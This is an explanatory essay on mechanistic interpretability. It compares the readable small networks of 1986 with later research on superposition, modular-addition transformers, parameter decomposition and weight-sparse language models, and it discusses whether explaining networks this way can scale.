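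Minsky and Papert thought that very large weights also undermined the claim that a network had learned something general. If the weights take more memory to store than a list of all the figures, they wrote, this "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction". The symmetry network's weights take less memory than such a list, because doubling a weight adds only one binary digit. For strings of 20 bits, its 40 incoming weights take a few hundred binary digits, while a list of the 1,024 symmetric strings takes about 20,000. Their objection applies to tasks whose weights grow much faster than exponentially.

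Rumelhart and colleagues ended their chapter by claiming to have answered Minsky and Papert's challenge, and they considered the pessimism about learning in multilayer networks misplaced. Papert conceded part of this. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay available on Daily Papert, he writes that people read *Perceptrons* as proof that the neural-network approach was dead, when it had really demonstrated serious limitations of one class of networks.

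Hinton largely agreed with the critics about scaling. His 1989 review described back-propagation as inadequate for larger tasks in its existing form. He estimated that training time on a serial computer grew roughly with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling the weights would make training take about eight times as long. Researchers have since used back-propagation to train networks with billions of weights, so the objection was a poor guide to what such training could eventually do. But the epilogue was about learning, and being able to train large networks did not make them any easier to read.

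### Inputs that nobody can list

A reader can check the 1986 networks on every possible input. This is impossible for a language model, which continues a given text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten items.

Losing the list matters less when the weights have a simple structure. Consider a network with 40 inputs that must compute the parity of three of them and ignore the rest. It has about a trillion possible inputs, but if all the weights from the other 37 inputs are zero, eight cases are enough to check it completely. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that standard training solves this kind of task in a number of steps that grows as a power of the number of inputs. The power depends on how many bits matter, and the number of steps is manageable when only three do.

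Training rarely sets irrelevant weights to exactly zero. If each of the 37 irrelevant weights into a hidden unit has a size of 0.05, together they can shift its net input by up to 1.85. A reader then has to either show that the margins are larger than this or accept that the explanation holds for typical inputs and may fail for rare ones.

### Functions that nobody has written down

The 1986 networks computed functions that researchers had chosen. A language model learns from examples of text, and nobody has a formula for the correct continuation. The rule "the sum is below four" fits one of the adder's hidden units, but someone who finds a language model unit that is active in certain sentences has no such rule to compare it with. Researchers therefore often study narrow questions with an obvious answer, such as which quotation mark should close a string in a computer program. The function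 is then known, but it covers only a tiny part of what the network does.

### Equivalent codes in spare units

Suppose a network has to pass two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, through two hidden units that simply output their net input. One solution gives each number its own unit. In another, the hidden units are

$$u_1 = x_1+x_2, \qquad u_2 = x_1-x_2$$

and the output units recover the numbers as $(u_1+u_2)/2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/2$. Both networks compute exactly the same function. In the second, however, neither hidden unit stands for either number, and anyone who looks for the unit that represents $x_1$ will not find it. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and the error on the task is the same for all of them.

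This is one way to explain why training has little tendency to give single units a meaning. Saturated logistic units limit mixing, because a unit that must be off or on cannot carry an arbitrary sum. Units in the nearly straight middle part of the logistic curve approximately allow mixing. Small networks with no spare units often need every unit to be near one of its extremes, which helps explain why several of the 1986 codes look so clean.

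In a mixture of this kind, neither number can be read from a single unit. But because there are as many units as numbers, a reader who finds the right combinations of units can still separate the two completely.

### More features than units

Separation is harder in superposition, when a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks about as small as those of 1986. A typical one has five input features, two hidden units and five outputs, and has to reproduce its input. The weights that connect the inputs to the hidden units are used in reverse to connect the hidden units to the outputs. The hidden units output their net input unchanged. Each output unit uses a ReLU, which replaces negative net inputs with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

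When many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five by arranging them as a regular pentagon in the plane of the two hidden units. The table uses hand-calculated weights for such a pentagon, scaled so that the network reproduces a single active feature exactly. Each output unit has a bias of −0.45.

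| Features on | Hidden units | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37, 1.14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.97, 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.57, 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the error that superposition causes when features 1 and 3 are both on. They lie on either side of feature 2, so their sum points towards feature 2, and the output wrongly shows feature 2 as present and features 1 and 3 as absent. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in only about one case in 1,000, so these errors are rare enough to tolerate. If each is on half the time, two or more are on in 81% of cases. Superposition is therefore worthwhile for features that are usually absent.

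The pentagon is the same kind of arrangement as the circle of codes in an encoder with two hidden units. In both, every hidden unit helps represent nearly every input. The encoder is still easy to explain, partly because exactly one input is on at a time, so codes never add up and interfere. The inputs are also known, so a reader can turn on each one and record its code. In a language model, many features can be active together, and nobody has a list of them.

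The first hidden unit in the table is strongly positive for feature 1, weakly positive for features 2 and 5, and negative for features 3 and 4. A reader who didn't know the five features would see a unit that responds to an odd assortment of inputs. Sums and differences of the two hidden units don't help, because two numbers can't determine five independent ones. The reader has to look for five directions in the plane and use the fact that few features are on at once.

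### Waves in a modular-addition network

A network can be readable even if its individual units are not. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, does addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, has about 227,000 weights and 512 units in its hidden layer.

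Sorting the pairs by the activity of one unit doesn't produce a rule like those in the 1985 adder, because the activity rises and falls in waves as either number increases. Nanda and colleagues therefore used Fourier analysis to describe the weights in terms of waves, and found that nearly everything important involved only five frequencies.

For each frequency $k$, the network places the number $a$ at the angle $wa$ on a circle, where $w=2\pi k/113$. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs with the identity

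$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and similarly for the sine. From these it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is 1 when $c$ is correct and lower for every other candidate.

With only one frequency, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong answers. At $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Its two scores add up to 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network uses these two frequencies and three others, so a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

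Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies. Removing any of the five made the answers worse, but removing all the others did not. These tests serve the same purpose as cutting a connection in the XOR network, but each frequency is spread over many units.

The case shows that a network can have many weights and still be readable. But this reading depended on favourable conditions, as the researchers knew the function, could run all its inputs, and had a mathematical tool suited to numbers that wrap around. Their description of the hidden layer is also approximate, unlike the weight-by-weight account of the symmetry network.

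### Dividing the weights into components

Fourier analysis suits modular addition, but for most tasks researchers have no such clue about which parts to look for. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried to find the parts automatically. Their method splits all the weights of a trained network into components that add up to the original weights. Each component can involve many units but should be as simple as possible, and only a few components should be needed for any one input.

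In the pentagon network, for example, the ten weights from inputs to hidden units can be split into five components, each consisting of one feature's two weights. When only feature 1 is on, removing the other four components does not change the output. Splitting the weights by hidden unit would give only two components, and almost every input would need both.

The method recovered the known components in small test networks like this one, but it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a version that needs less computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It estimates how far each component can be switched off for a given input, then tests the estimate by switching components off at random. They applied it to somewhat larger toy networks. These networks are a necessary test because researchers know the right answer, but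 success on them doesn't show that the weights of a language model divide into components as neatly.

### Training language models with few connections

Researchers can also train a network whose units are more likely to be good parts, instead of looking for better parts in a finished network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

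The example with $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows why this should help. Giving each number its own hidden unit takes four nonzero weights, two into the hidden units and two out of them, while the mixed version takes eight. Both solutions do the task equally well, but a limit on the number of weights favors the one with fewer. The negation network of 1985 was easy to explain for a similar reason, since its unneeded weights had gone to zero on their own.

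To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well, holding every unit outside the circuit at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

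One of the circuits they explain by hand has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a unit or one of the channels through which layers exchange numbers. It decides whether a string in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and it works in two steps:

1. One unit in the first layer is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
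2. Later in the network, an attention head, which lets one position in a text collect information from earlier positions, uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It then copies the value of the second unit to the end of the string, where it favours the matching mark.

Like the explanations of 1986, this one gives a role to every unit and connection in the circuit. Such an explanation can also predict mistakes, as it does for another circuit with only 7 nodes and 4 connections. That circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. The network marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and uses a high average as a sign of nesting.

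The average for a fixed number of opening brackets falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among eight items give 0.25, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.125 that one gives among eight. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with nothing removed from it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar average.

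These explanations cover much less of the network than the 1986 ones did. The quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning in other Python code. Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks they explained by hand partly because the circuits looked simple, so these explanations are probably better than average.

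Reading circuits by hand is also slow. Each of the three explanations took a researcher about a day. If a day's work covered all 41 connections of such a circuit, a model with ten million nonzero weights would take nearly 250,000 days, or about a thousand working years. This estimate is crude, since later circuits might reuse parts that researchers already understand, but reading a whole model this way would still be impractical.

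Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its readability. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with translators between the two at every layer so that parts of one could replace parts of the other. The results are preliminary, and such an explanation is only as accurate as the translation.

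### One weight at a time

Automation could save researchers time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a procedure for explaining single weights and testing each explanation with two complementary checks. The paper applies the procedure to a sparse model trained on code, two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one ordinary, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights.

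The study concludes that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models have explanations of their own, while the same is not true of ordinary models. That fraction includes the zero weights, which need no explanation and would make the fraction large by themselves if 999 weights in 1,000 were zero. It is more informative that a substantial share of the nonzero weights also have explanations of their own.

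Explaining every weight separately would not fully explain a network. The study points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In the symmetry network, a reader can correctly describe the weight of 14.2 from the first input as "pushes the left unit up when the first bit is on". To explain the network, the reader must also see that this weight balances the −14.2 on the other side and is about twice as large as the 7.2.

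### A network with 432 weights that nobody has explained

Small size doesn't guarantee success either. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. The next largest they had spent substantial effort on had 432 weights, and they had failed to explain it fully.

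Both networks read a list of numbers one at a time and have to report the position of the second-largest. The 32-weight network has four hidden units and handles lists of three numbers, while the 432-weight network has 16 hidden units and handles lists of ten. At each step, the hidden units receive the new number and their previous outputs.

The network is hard to explain even though its function is as simple to state as any in the 1986 chapter. The inputs are real numbers, so no one can list them all. The hidden units are ReLUs, so at each of ten steps each unit is either off or passes on its net input. That makes 160 on-or-off states for one list, and a different combination of states gives a different formula for the output. Many combinations never occur, but a complete explanation has to cover those that do.

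The Alignment Research Center also sets a demanding standard, under which an explanation should let someone estimate from the weights how often the network is right, about as accurately as they could by testing it on random lists with the same amount of computing. Describing the general strategy is not enough, because these networks make mistakes and the explanation has to predict how often. The reading of the symmetry network would meet this standard, since it gives the correct answer and the margin for every string. The quotation-mark circuit has not been tested this way.

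### Whether reading fails with scale

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that the whole project of mechanistic interpretability is mistaken. They compare large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A network may fill a terabyte of storage, and they doubt that anyone can compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend starting from patterns in the activity of the whole network and working down only as far as necessary.

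The 432-weight network supports their pessimism, since it was hard to explain even at a size where storage is no issue. The modular-addition network is evidence against it. That network has about 500 times as many weights, yet a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what it does, because its weights repeat the same pattern at five frequencies. So whether a network can be explained depends on how much of its behaviour follows from regularities that apply to many weights at once, not on the number of weights. The two networks may differ in this because modular addition has a symmetry that finding the second-largest number lacks. The different standards also account for part of the contrast, since Nanda and colleagues could leave small errors unexplained.

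Researchers who expect reading to work claim that ordinary networks have better parts than single units, and that superposition hides them. Gao and colleagues describe this hypothesis as saying that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one with few connections. If it is right, explaining the larger network would explain the ordinary one, up to the error of the approximation. If it is only partly right, any list of parts will leave out some of what the ordinary network does.

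The sparse models can't settle this, because their training forced them to have few connections. The evidence has to come from ordinary networks, through methods such as weight components or the translators between sparse and ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, still leaves finding a readable set of parts for ordinary models' weights to future work.
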